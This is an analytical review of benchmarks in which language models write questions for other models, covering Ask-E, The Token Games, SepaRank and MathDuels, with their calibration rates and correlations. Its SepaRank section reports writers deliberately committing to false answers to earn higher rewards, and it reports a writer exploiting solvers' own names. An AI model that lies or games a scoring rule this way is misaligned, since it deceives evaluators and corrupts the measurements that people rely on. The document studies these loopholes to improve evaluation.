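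A writer that never adapts to the pair could do much better than 16.3% just by choosing a harder question. If it always asked the same question, and 10 of the 20 solvers could answer it, the question would be calibrated for every pair in which one solver can answer and the other can't. That is 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs, or 52.6%, more than Gemini achieved with four trial questions in every session. Random variation in the solvers' answers would lower this figure by less than three points.

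The overall results of the highest- and lowest-scoring writers, as given in the earlier version, are in fact close to what a single fixed question would produce:

| | Too easy | Calibrated | Too hard or no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| Calculated: one question that 13 of 20 solvers can answer | 41% | 48% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| Calculated: one question that 17 of 20 solvers can answer | 72% | 27% | 2% |

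This makes the totals, and the drop to 16.3%, weaker evidence of adaptation than they seem. The two writers may still be adapting, though, because many different mixes of questions can lead to the same totals.

The results for individual pairs suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted its questions to the solvers only partially, at most. Its questions tended to be too easy when both solvers were large and too hard when both were small, as would be expected if they stayed near a middle difficulty. Its calibration rate was lowest for pairs of highly capable solvers and highest for pairs of one small and one large solver. The rate was at least 60% for pairs with one solver under 4 billion parameters and the other over 8 billion. This minimum is calculated from the 288 calibrated sessions that Pratt and colleagues report for these pairs, assuming 48 pairs, the most possible even if all three Gemini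 solvers count as large.

### Easy and hard targets

Comparing an easy target with a hard one gives better evidence that some writers adapt. Pratt and colleagues picked two pairs of similar solvers. The easy target lay between two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4b-it, and the hard one between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. They measured the difficulty of the questions written for each target by how often Qwen3.5-2B, a model outside both pairs, failed them. The successful questions included finding the last three digits of 3^19999 and counting the triangles that contain the centre of a regular 42-sided polygon and have their corners at its vertices.

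The most capable writers wrote much harder questions for the hard target than for the other one, while the less capable writers showed little or no difference. The better writers therefore respond to the solvers they are given, at least when the targets are far apart. But the comparison covers only two of the 190 targets and doesn't show whether a writer can distinguish between two that are close together.

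The weaker writers' failure to adapt is consistent with the calculation for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A model can apparently score about 25% on Ask-E by writing questions of roughly the same difficulty for everyone.

This complicates the claim that the calibration rate follows general ability. If a writer adapts its questions little to each pair, its rate mainly reflects how hard those questions usually are, and making them harder raises the rate only up to a point. A question that 3 of the 20 solvers can answer is calibrated for 51 pairs, the same number as a question that 17 can answer. Since all five writers miss mainly by writing questions that are too easy, harder questions would generally have raised their scores. But a more capable model that wrote much harder questions, without fitting them to the pair, could score lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

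One could measure adaptation more directly by grading each final question from Gemini's sessions against the other 189 pairs. If the questions did about as well with those pairs as with their own, fitting the question to the pair would explain little of Gemini's score. If the rate fell sharply, Pratt and colleagues would be right that the score comes from adaptation.

### Is the stronger solver usually the one that succeeds?

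A question could also count as calibrated through luck, if two solvers of similar ability answer inconsistently and only one happens to be right. When this happens, the weaker solver should often be the correct one. Pratt and colleagues found that, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weaker solver was correct in 75 of 853 calibrated sessions (8.8%). The figure was 9 of 288 (3.1%) when one solver had fewer than 4 billion parameters and the other more than 8 billion.

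These figures look slightly better than they should because Pratt and colleagues define the weaker solver in each pair as the one that correctly answers fewer of the pair's ten final questions. Questions that both solvers get right or both get wrong don't affect which solver has fewer correct answers, so the weaker solver can never win more than half of the pair's calibrated sessions.

The fair baseline is therefore well below 50%. The average pair had four or five calibrated sessions. If a coin toss decided each one, the solver with fewer wins would win between 23% and 31% of the sessions, depending on how one counts ties. The observed 8.8% is far below that, so Gemini's questions do mostly detect real differences between the solvers. Even splits occurred mainly among pairs of similar ability, where it is least clear which solver is stronger.

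This is good evidence that the outcomes aren't mostly noise. It is less informative about the writer, because a writer would get the same result just by making multiplications longer until one solver failed.

### Grading with a different model

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring writer and also the cross-check solver. The cross-check runs separately and receives only the question, so the writer can't influence it directly. But two copies of the same model may interpret an ambiguous question the same way or make the same mistake, which could give Gemini an advantage.

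To test this, Pratt and colleagues regraded every session using an answer from Claude Opus 5, whose developer, Anthropic, made none of the writers or boundary solvers. No calibration rate changed by more than 0.6 points, and the order of the five writers stayed the same. Such an advantage can therefore explain very little of Gemini's 7.5-point lead.

The regrading changed only the answer key, so any distortion from the questions or from the boundary solvers' answers, such as a solver running out of space, would affect both sets of grades.

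### What the claim about general ability rests on

Pratt and colleagues base the claim on their observation that more capable models did better. They give no correlation coefficient and don't compare the five rates with the same models' scores on another test.

The comparisons within model families are the most convincing evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19.7 points higher than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with both at the low reasoning setting. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.2 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter one, with reasoning off for both. Both gaps are far too large to be chance, and neither comes from a difference in settings. They show that a much stronger model in the same family writes better questions for Ask-E.

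Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret because the reasoning settings differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran at high reasoning effort and only tied with Qwen3.5-27B, which ran without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer, ran at the lowest of the three reasoning levels that *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports for it. The rates therefore apply only to these settings and could change if every model ran at its best one. A higher setting might raise Gemini's score, but it might also use up the space allowed for each reply.

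Scores from outside Ask-E don't fully match its ranking of the models either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scores 34 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding, according to The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*. Qwen3.5-4B scores 23 with reasoning off, the setting Ask-E used, according to Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)*. Yet Qwen3.5-4B's calibration rate is two points higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's.

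Those two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so Flash-Lite's 11-point lead on a broad index brought no visible advantage in question writing, though this isn't a clear reversal. The claim could still hold if Flash-Lite earned its index score at a higher reasoning setting than Ask-E used, or if its lead comes from subjects other than mathematics.

Other index scores have the same problem. In Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scores 42, but that score is with reasoning on. Testing the claim properly would require outside scores for the exact configurations that wrote the questions.

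Both Qwen writers are also boundary solvers, so each sometimes writes questions for a pair that includes itself. This probably has little effect on their scores. Each model is in 19 of the 190 pairs, which make up 10% of its sessions as a writer, so even a 20-point advantage in those sessions would raise its overall rate by only two points. That could explain the gap between the bottom two writers but not the gaps between the three levels.

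A broader family advantage would be harder to rule out. Eight of the 20 boundary solvers are Qwen models, and two more are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further. Of the 190 pairs, 145 include at least one of these ten. If related models find the same things difficult, Qwen writers could have an advantage in most sessions. That would help explain why Qwen3.5-27B did as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Pratt and colleagues don't test for this effect, and it may not exist.

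Scores for more models would help answer many of these questions. The paper's appendix lists medium reasoning effort as the setting for Claude and GPT question writers and cites the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, but neither version of the paper reports scores for them. The cost of running them could be the reason. Their scores would have added two model families and perhaps a second model at Gemini 3.1 Pro's level. Only one of the scored models is in the top group, and it ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so the published scores can't show whether the calibration rate keeps rising among models more capable than that.

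## Do models that write harder questions also do better on other benchmarks?

Two other projects have published correlations between scores on a question-writing benchmark and scores on established tests, which Pratt and colleagues do not report. They are The Token Games, the puzzle duels that Henniger and Poesia modelled on the contest of 1535, and SepaRank, which Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*. The correlations were high for both, but neither sets a target difficulty as Ask-E does. SepaRank comes closer because it rewards questions on which solvers disagree.

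### How a puzzle duel works

Every question in The Token Games is a programming puzzle, a short Python function that takes an input and returns True or False. The solver has to find an input that makes it return True. In one duel, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a function that returns True if u and v are positive whole numbers, u² − 61v² = 1, and v is greater than 10^17. Anyone can check an answer by running the function, but finding one takes some number theory.

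The writer must also supply a working answer to its own puzzle. If that answer fails, the opponent gets a point without solving anything. If the writer's answer works and the opponent's fails, the writer gets the point. If both work, neither scores. Gemini lost the point on its own puzzle because it made an error in a long multiplication. Its method was right, but only the first few digits of its two numbers were correct.

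The two models take turns as writer until each has written seven puzzles, and both can see the earlier puzzles and results. The model with more points wins. Henniger and Poesia entered 16 models, two of them a second time at a low reasoning setting, for a total of 18 contestants. Each contestant met every other one six times, which produced 918 duels and 12,852 puzzles. The tournament cost about $2,350, far less than the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam.

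An Elo rating, the kind used in chess, turns the results into one number per model. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B - rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 rating points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. The formula has the same shape as the Rasch model, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. Henniger and Poesia count a draw as half a win and choose the ratings that best fit all the duels. They also rate each model separately as a writer and as a solver. A simpler measure is the writer's win rate, the share of its puzzles that have a correct answer and defeat the opponent.

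### The correlations in The Token Games

The table shows rank correlations with four other benchmarks. ARC-AGI has abstract pattern puzzles, and SWE-Bench Pro has software engineering tasks. The intervals are for the writer's rating.

| Other benchmark | Contestants with a score | Writer's win rate | Writer's rating | 95% interval | Solver's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 13 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.90 |
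| GPQA Diamond | 17 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.40 to 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.24 to 0.91 | 0.82 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.31 to 0.91 | 0.68 |

All of these correlations are positive, and those for the writer's rating stay statistically significant when any single contestant is left out. Better question writers therefore tend to score higher on other benchmarks, but the wide intervals make it hard to say how much higher. The correlations also depend on the scoring method. The correlation with SWE-Bench Pro is 0.57 for the win rate and 0.72 for the rating, although both measures come from the same duels.

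Across the ten models in the study's first edition, the correlation between the writer's win rate and its score on Humanity's Last Exam was only 0.35, but it rose to 0.53 when GPT-5.2 was excluded. GPT-5.2 ranked third of the ten on Humanity's Last Exam but gave wrong answers to 88 of its own 90 puzzles. Henniger and Poesia suspected that its public exam score came from a higher reasoning setting than the one they had used. GPT-5.2 isn't in the larger tournament, so the higher correlations there may partly reflect a different choice of models.

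The duels are fairly repeatable. Each pairing took place three times with the same model starting, and in 61% of cases all three duels ended the same way. In 18%, each model won at least once. Results were steadiest for very weak and very strong contestants. GPT-4o had the same result all three times in 97% of its pairings, compared with only 44% for two Claude models in the middle of the field.

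Models that are better at writing questions in The Token Games also tend to be better at solving them, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two win rates. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the weak and strong contestants. Among the ten best solvers, the correlation is only about 0.3, calculated from the published results. Some of this drop is expected, because a correlation nearly always shrinks when the range of ability is narrower. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the third-best writer but only the eighth-best solver.

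Other projects found a weaker link. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models wrote questions that had to survive criticism from other models, and the rank correlation between ratings for writing and answering was 0.69. *LivingArena* (2026) has models probe each other for gaps in their knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly 91.3% of the time but came last as a question writer, because the benchmark rejected 30% of its questions. The models' typical faults were calculations that contradicted the stated answer and programming questions whose answers depended on an unspecified version of the language. Sometimes a model noticed the flaw while checking its question but submitted the question unchanged.

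### What it takes to win as a writer

A model writing a puzzle in The Token Games can fail by getting its own answer wrong or by making the puzzle too easy for its opponent. The table gives outcomes for some of the contestants, as shares of the 714 puzzles each wrote. For the last column, Henniger and Poesia gave all the valid puzzles (those with a correct sample answer) to the same three models after the tournament.

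| Question writer | Own answer wrong | Opponent solved it | Writer won | Success rate of the three later solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 33% | 60% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 52% | 38% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 56% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 68% | 29% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning | 66% | 24% | 10% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 95% | 2% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 25% | 0.1% | 96% |

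Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o both have win rates near zero, for different reasons. Haiku nearly always answered its own puzzles correctly, but its opponents nearly always solved them too. GPT-4o got three quarters of its own puzzles wrong, and the rest were easy.

Contestants scored more points from writers' mistakes than from hard puzzles. Of the 5,711 points scored, 3,621 (63%) went to a solver because the writer's own answer was wrong. Some of these mistakes had little to do with judging difficulty. GPT-5.5 wrote a sound puzzle about elliptic curves but got one digit wrong when it wrote out a 64-digit constant from memory. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a small puzzle based on the RSA cipher and then couldn't do the arithmetic to answer it.

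The writer's score therefore partly measures careful problem solving, which most other benchmarks also measure. This probably raises the correlations in the first table. It also makes them weaker support for Ask-E, which doesn't use the writer's own answer. A model that can tell exactly how hard a question is but makes mistakes in long calculations would do badly in The Token Games and might do well in Ask-E.

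The writers did make some use of experience. They won with 13% of their puzzles in the first turn of a duel and 19% in the last, even though the share of wrong answers also rose, from 23% to 28%. Unlike in Ask-E, they were not penalized for making a puzzle too hard for the opponent, so they could try to write a harder one each turn.

### Did the best writers win with hidden keys?

Henniger and Poesia found that the strongest writers tend to write puzzles about hashing and cryptography, which solvers get right least often. A hash function turns any text into a string of digits that is easy to compute but practically impossible to turn back into the text. A writer that starts from the text therefore already knows the answer that solvers have to find. Some of the high win rates might reflect a good choice of topic more than a deep understanding of what makes a puzzle hard.

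GPT-5.4 used such a trick against Grok 4.20. Its six-line function disguised a request to find a factor of a very large number. The intended factor was 2^127 − 1, a famous prime, and Grok failed to find it. The trick fails when the opponent also knows the secret. GPT-5.5 asked for a missing number in the first block of the Bitcoin ledger. A solver who didn't know the number would have to search four billion possibilities, but Claude Opus 4.7 remembered it.

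One reply to this objection is that the three later solvers found the same writers' puzzles hard as the duel opponents had. Ranking the 18 writers by how often their valid puzzles went unsolved gives almost the same order for the later solvers as for the duels, with a rank correlation of 0.99, calculated from the published results. So a puzzle's difficulty doesn't depend on who happened to be the opponent. But the puzzles may still have been hard because of hidden keys, since any solver without the key would struggle with them, whether it was in the duel or not.

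The second reply is stronger. Henniger and Poesia gave every writer its own puzzles again, without its notes. For 95% of the valid puzzles, either the writer or its opponent in the duel found an answer. A writer that had relied on a key in its notes should have been unable to solve its puzzles without them.

But that 95% includes all the easy puzzles that the opponent had solved. Only the 2,090 puzzles that won a point matter for the objection. The published totals imply that the writers failed on more than a fifth of these when they saw them again. GPT-5.4 failed on 99 of its 431 (23%), and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on about 36%.

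If we recalculate the scores without those puzzles, crediting a writer only for winning puzzles it could solve afresh, GPT-5.4 drops from 60% to 46%, GPT-5.5 from 38% to 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 34% to 27%. The top four keep their order, and the new ranking of all 18 contestants has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the old one. Keys that existed only in the writers' notes therefore raised some scores but barely affected the ranking.

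The recalculation doesn't detect keys that a model has memorized. GPT-5.4 might well produce the same famous prime in a fresh session, because it would have the same habits as the model that wrote the puzzle, just as Fior could have solved his own cubics again. Whether that counts against the score depends on what the test is for. Knowing about unusual primes is a kind of ability, and benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam reward a lot of such knowledge, but it differs from knowing what a given solver will find difficult.

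It would help to recalculate the correlations without any cryptography puzzles. The available figures suggest that removing just those about elliptic-curve cryptography would have a limited effect. GPT-5.5 wrote 27 of these puzzles, and no other contestant wrote any. Even if it had won with all 27, they would account for only about a tenth of its 273 wins.

### SepaRank: a reward for disagreement

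In SepaRank, the writer writes a question with two possible answers and commits to one of them. Several solvers then assign a probability to each answer. The writer's reward grows with the spread of the solvers' probabilities. If three solvers give an answer a 90% chance and two give it 10%, the spread is large. If all five give it 90%, or all give it 50%, there is no spread and the writer gets no reward.

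This is meant to prevent questions that rely on private information from scoring well. If a question asks which of two numbers the writer is thinking of, capable solvers should all answer 50%, so the question gets no points. As in Ask-E, this also discourages questions that are too easy or too hard, because solvers agree about very easy questions and should be equally unsure about hopeless ones.

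The solvers' own score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better. A solver that gives an answer 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on every question. GPT-4o mini did worse, averaging 0.388, because it favored the wrong answer 40% of the time and was still confident.

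Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models from five companies. In each round, every model wrote one question, and five of the others answered it. In one version, the writer asked its question in ordinary language. In the other, it wrote a Python program, and the solvers had to predict whether the program would output 0 or 1. A model's total score for each round is the average of how far it was above or below the others as a writer and as a solver.

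Models' total scores on Ask-E have a rank correlation of 0.94 with their average scores on a set of other benchmarks. For single benchmarks, the correlation ranges from 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics, to 0.95 for Winogrande, a test of common sense in reading. It is 0.70 for AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The correlation is therefore weaker for some tests in mathematics, Ask-E's own subject, though this may be because the models' scores on those tests are close together.

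Han and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are wide because they could afford only a limited number of games. Having only 11 models adds to the uncertainty. Even if every model's score were exact, a correlation of 0.94 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.98 by the usual approximation. Reasoning settings also affect the results. Most models ran with little or no reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the five writers in Ask-E, did badly until the researchers turned its reasoning on.

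### How much of the 0.94 is due to question writing?

Half of the SepaRank total comes from answering questions, so the 0.94 correlation doesn't measure question writing alone. Han and colleagues give no separate figure for the writers' rewards.

If models differed as much and as consistently in writing as in answering, but writing had nothing to do with general ability, the total score would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the other benchmarks, even if answering matched them perfectly. The reported correlation of 0.94 makes this unlikely. But if the writing scores were mostly luck, the luck would largely even out over 200 rounds, and the total would follow the answering scores. A correlation of 0.94 would then be quite possible, and it would not be evidence of a link between writing and general ability.

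The reward for spread also has loopholes. One writer asked the solvers whether their own player name was among five listed names. This is easy to answer, but the solvers' truthful answers will differ. Han and colleagues also point out that a writer could join many small questions into one. If one solver gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, they are hard to tell apart on a single step. On a chain of 50 steps, the first gets every step right 61% of the time and the second only 8%. None of the models tried this. It could be a legitimate way to make a harder question, but it shares the weakness of the adjustable multiplication questions.

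### False answers

SepaRank scores solvers against the answer that the question's writer committed to, with no independent check that the answer is true. Han and colleagues chose this design so that the method would still work when nobody can check the answers. As a result, a writer can deliberately commit to a false answer to its own question.

In the version with programs, the researchers could run each program to check whether the writer had lied. Writers committed to the real output 87% of the time. A false commitment earned 2.4 times the reward of an honest one on average, so about a quarter of the writing rewards came from the 13% of questions with a false answer. Han and colleagues suggest that the lies split the solvers, with some working out what the program does and trusting the result, and others expecting a trick. GPT-5.5, the model with the best total, was also the least honest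 writer. It reused the same type of program, sometimes committing to the true output and sometimes to a false one.

The lies also affect the answering half of the score, because predicting a liar's answer takes a different skill from solving the question. In a further test with reasoning switched on, one writer's question was whether 2 + 2 equals 4, and it committed to "no". Qwen 3.7 Max then treated this writer as unpredictable and answered 50% to its later question, which caps the loss at 0.25. Another writer repeatedly used the question of whether the current year was 2025 or 2026 and committed to "yes" each time. Kimi K2.7 followed the pattern and answered "yes" with full confidence, regardless of the date.

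Ask-E and The Token Games are not open to this trick, because neither takes the writer's word for the right answer.

### Able to write a hard question, but willing?

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked lower in SepaRank's program version than its results elsewhere suggest, and Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to the programs it wrote. It committed to the true output 97.5% of the time, but it put comments in 92% of its programs and explained the calculation as it went along in 70%. Comments and explanations are good programming practice, but they help every solver reach the same answer, and a writer scores nothing when the solvers agree.

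The low score may therefore be weak evidence of whether Opus 4.8 could have written a program that divided the solvers. In The Token Games, where the instructions are to make the puzzle as hard as possible, Opus 4.8 was the fourth-best writer of 18. This fits the idea that Opus 4.8 was being helpful, and that it can write hard puzzles when the task clearly calls for them. It isn't proof, because the two benchmarks also differ in their reasoning settings and the kind of puzzle.

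GPT-5 mini also helped its opponents in the first edition of The Token Games, often by explaining its puzzles in comments they could read and sometimes by including the expected answer. Stronger models revealed less. Henniger and Poesia saw no model use comments to mislead an opponent, although the rules didn't forbid it.

A question-writing score of this kind depends on how ruthlessly a model competes as well as on how capable it is. If a developer trained a model to write clearer code and never state a false answer, its SepaRank score could fall even though its ability hadn't changed. The correlation with other benchmarks would reveal this scoring artefact only if a very capable model competed less ruthlessly, and here the most capable model, GPT-5.5, was also the most ruthless.

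Some of this would be easy to test. A program could strip the comments from every puzzle before the solvers see it, and in SepaRank's program version it could also cancel any question with a false answer. If Opus 4.8 then rose to about the level its other results suggest, willingness would probably explain its low score. Ask-E's many too-easy questions could come from a model that can't write harder ones or from one that is used to making things easy to follow. Varying how strongly the instructions urge the writer to make one of the two solvers fail could help distinguish these explanations.

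## Are writing questions and answering them one ability or two?

In *The Token Games*, models' success at solving questions and their success at writing them had a rank correlation of 0.81. *MathDuels*, the other benchmark modelled on the contest of 1535, finds a weaker link and concludes that the two skills are "partially decoupled". If that is right, a model's general ability only partly determines what a question-writing score such as the calibration rate measures. Whether it is right depends a good deal on how *MathDuels* rates writers.

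### How MathDuels rates a writer

MathDuels had 19 entrants: 15 models, four of which entered at both a high and a low reasoning setting. Each entrant wrote 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics, and tried to solve everyone else's. The writing had three stages:

1. The model received an area of mathematics and wrote a prompt asking for a hard problem in it.
2. The same model received its own prompt and wrote a problem with an answer.
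3. The model rewrote the problem, once or several times, to make it harder.

The instructions described the competition and asked for difficult problems, but left the content and style to the model.

A program compared each solver's answer with the writer's. If any differed, a verifier (GPT-5.4 at high reasoning) read the problem and all the different answers, decided whether the problem had a single correct answer and, if so, picked it. The verifier excluded 11 of the 570 problems. If a problem was sound but the writer's answer was wrong, the problem stayed in with a corrected answer. For example, one problem by Kimi K2.5 was to count the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two numbers differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. This is the same as choosing hours on a clock face that are all at least three hours apart, and there are 98 ways to do it. Kimi's answer was 199, but 84% of the solvers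 got it right.

Solvers made 10,062 attempts at the other 559 problems. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to all the attempts at once, finding the solver abilities and problem difficulties that make the observed results most likely. This is fairer than counting how often solvers fail a writer's problems, because no solver attempts its own. For example, GPT-5.4 is the best solver but never attempts the problems it wrote, and the fit allows for that. The researchers then converted abilities and difficulties to an Elo scale like the one in The Token Games.

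A writer's rating is the average difficulty of its problems. If the writer answers one of them incorrectly, that problem counts as no harder than the average of those it answered correctly.

Of the valid problems, 39% were answered correctly by every solver, which leaves an average of about 18 problems per writer that at least one solver failed. The Rasch model can't assign a finite difficulty to a problem that everyone solves, because the fit keeps improving as the assumed difficulty falls. The fit therefore includes a penalty for extreme difficulties, and the strength of this penalty determines where the easiest problems fall on the scale.

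### Who solves and who writes

The table shows seven of the 19 entrants, with ratings from *MathDuels*.

| Entrant | Solver rating | Solver rank | Writer rating | Writer rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 2268 | 1 | 1473 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 2214 | 2 | 1624 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 2047 | 3 | 1427 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1972 | 5 | 1123 | 13 |
| Grok 4.20, high reasoning | 1950 | 7 | 1020 | 19 |
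| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 1944 | 8 | 1401 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 1264 | 19 | 1226 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 is the best solver, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best writer. Solvers answered 62.9% of Gemini's problems correctly, the lowest share for any writer. Grok 4.20 is seventh as a solver and last as a writer.

The researchers don't report a correlation between the two ratings. The squared rank differences calculated from their full table add up to 462, so Spearman's rho is 1 - 6 × 462 / (19 × 360), or about 0.59. Grok 4.20 and the low-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash contribute more than half of that sum, and without them rho would be 0.79. This doesn't justify excluding them, but much of the "decoupling" comes from these two entrants.

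The sample problems give some idea of what Grok 4.20 did differently. One of its problems was to find the degree of a certain number field, which takes a textbook formula and multiplying 3 by 6. Every solver got it right. One of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems was to count the groups with 2,024 elements that meet an unusual condition. No single formula gives the answer, and fewer than half of the solvers found it.

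Advanced mathematics alone doesn't make a problem hard. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem that needs several graduate-level concepts, and 89% of solvers got it right, because anyone who recognizes the concepts knows what to do next. It also wrote a much plainer problem about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon, where the solver first has to find a workable way of counting, and only 58% solved it. A model that judges difficulty by how advanced the material sounds would wrongly rank the topology problem as harder, even if it could solve both.

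The same table also contains evidence that writing and solving depend on something in common. All four models that entered twice got lower ratings in both roles at the low reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 lost 310 points as a solver and 158 as a writer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost over 400 in each. Of the problems written by the two strongest solvers, 27.6% stumped at least one of the three best older solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by everyone else. The 27.6% figure is based on 275 problems, though, and two models writing 30 each would produce only 60, so it presumably comes from a larger set.

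### Why the link is weaker than in The Token Games

Chance could explain the difference. With 19 entrants, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, which overlaps the interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.93 for The Token Games.

The choice of models also matters, because much of the 0.81 correlation in The Token Games comes from the gap between weak and strong models. Without the four weakest solvers, the correlation falls to about 0.59, the same as in MathDuels. The comparison is rough, because MathDuels also includes a few weak solvers, but it removes most of the reason to think the two benchmarks disagree.

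The Token Games and MathDuels also treat a writer's mistakes differently. Kimi would have lost the point for its subset problem in The Token Games. MathDuels corrects the answer and only limits the credit, so the problem still counts towards Kimi's rating. Writing would probably look more like a separate skill under MathDuels' rule, because the score depends less on careful solving.

Finally, the writer ratings in MathDuels are less precise because each is based on 30 problems, compared with 714 puzzles in The Token Games. Random error in writer or solver ratings lowers the correlation between them. Flawed problems add to the error. If an ambiguous problem gets past the verifier, solvers give different answers, so the problem looks hard and raises its writer's rating. One problem rated 900 points too hard adds 30 points to a writer's average, which is more than the average gap of 19 points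 between the 12 lowest-rated writers.

To check the verifier, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated its work on 414 problems. The two models picked the same correct answer 99.4% of the time and agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. But that still leaves roughly 10 of the 414 problems on which they disagreed about exclusion, and GPT-5.4 had excluded only 11 in the whole tournament. The models may agree that most problems are fine and still disagree about which ones are flawed.

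### Does a gift for writing carry over to another benchmark?

If writing questions were a separate ability from answering them, a model that writes them well in one benchmark should also write them well in another. But Grok 4.20 writes far worse than it solves in MathDuels, while in The Token Games it ranked higher as a writer (seventh of 18) than as a solver (12th).

Seven models appear in both benchmarks: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives rank correlations across these seven, calculated from the ratings in *MathDuels* and the success rates that Henniger and Poesia report.

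| | Writing in The Token Games | Solving in The Token Games |
|---|---|---|
| Writing in MathDuels | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Solving in MathDuels | 0.75 | 0.61 |

If writing and solving were separate abilities, the writing scores from the two benchmarks should correlate most strongly with each other, and so should the solving scores. Instead, writing scores in The Token Games correlate most strongly with solving scores in MathDuels. With only seven models, none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero or from one another, so they can't show that writing and solving are one ability. But they also don't support the idea that MathDuels has detected a stable writing talent that solving tests miss. It's at least as plausible that a writing score reflects ability plus habits that help or hurt in that benchmark's format.

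### The same writers with different prompts

The prompt is one of those influences. *MathDuels* tested what each of the three writing stages contributes by having its four strongest writers produce problems with one, two or all three of them.

| Writing procedure | Wrong answers out of 432 | Error rate | Error rate if solvers can run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the problem directly | 22 | 5.1% | 3.0% |
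| Write a prompt first | 41 | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Write a prompt first, then make the problem harder | 108 | 25.0% | 21.1% |

Every row uses the same models, yet solvers made five times as many mistakes on questions written with the full procedure as on those written with the simplest one. Running code helped them only a little, so the added difficulty isn't mainly long arithmetic.

This effect is about as large as the differences between writers. In the main tournament, solvers failed 37.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems. The average across all writers' problems was between 7.8% and 17.5%, depending on the area of mathematics. A middling writer with a good procedure might therefore score about the same as a top writer with a poor one. A writing rating describes a model together with its instructions rather than a fixed trait of the model.

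The rankings could still be stable if every model gained equally from the extra stages. The only reported results are totals for the four writers combined, so it's unclear whether any of them changed rank. The gains could well be uneven, since the later stages require a model to plan its own work and improve on its first attempt, and some models may be better at that than others.

Ask-E has no separate step for making a question harder. Its writers miss the target difficulty mostly by writing questions that are too easy, so adding such a step might raise their calibration rates without any change in the models.

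### Separate strengths for answering and writing

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for questions too advanced for people to write an answer key. An answer counts as correct if nobody can show that it contains a specific error.

Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all, and supplied an answer to each. If another model could show that a question was ill-posed or that the writer's answer was wrong, the question was rejected. The writer had up to five attempts to produce a valid one. The other seven models then answered, and the writer could accept each answer or point out an error. In a dispute, the two models debated and the remaining models voted. If the vote was not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided, which happened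 in only 44 disputes over answers.

Marro and colleagues estimate one strength for answering and another for writing with an extension of the Rasch model:

P(answer stands) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(answering strength - writing strength - extra difficulty)))

A model's writing strength is how hard its questions are in general, and a question's extra difficulty is how far it departs from that level. MathDuels produces a similar measure by estimating each problem's difficulty and then averaging the estimates.

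The writing strength also depends on how well a model checks answers, because an answer automatically counts as correct if the question's writer accepts it. A writer that overlooks errors will therefore seem to write easy questions. Writers accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers they received. Finding errors in a solution is similar to solving the problem, so this rule probably makes the writing and answering strengths look more alike than they are.

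Invalid questions do not affect a model's writing strength. The four strongest models wrote a valid question in all 44 areas, but GPT-3.5 did so in only eight, and the other models failed just one of their 56 attempts at those questions. GPT-3.5 still ranks sixth of eight as a writer, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4, so the order at the bottom of the ranking means very little.

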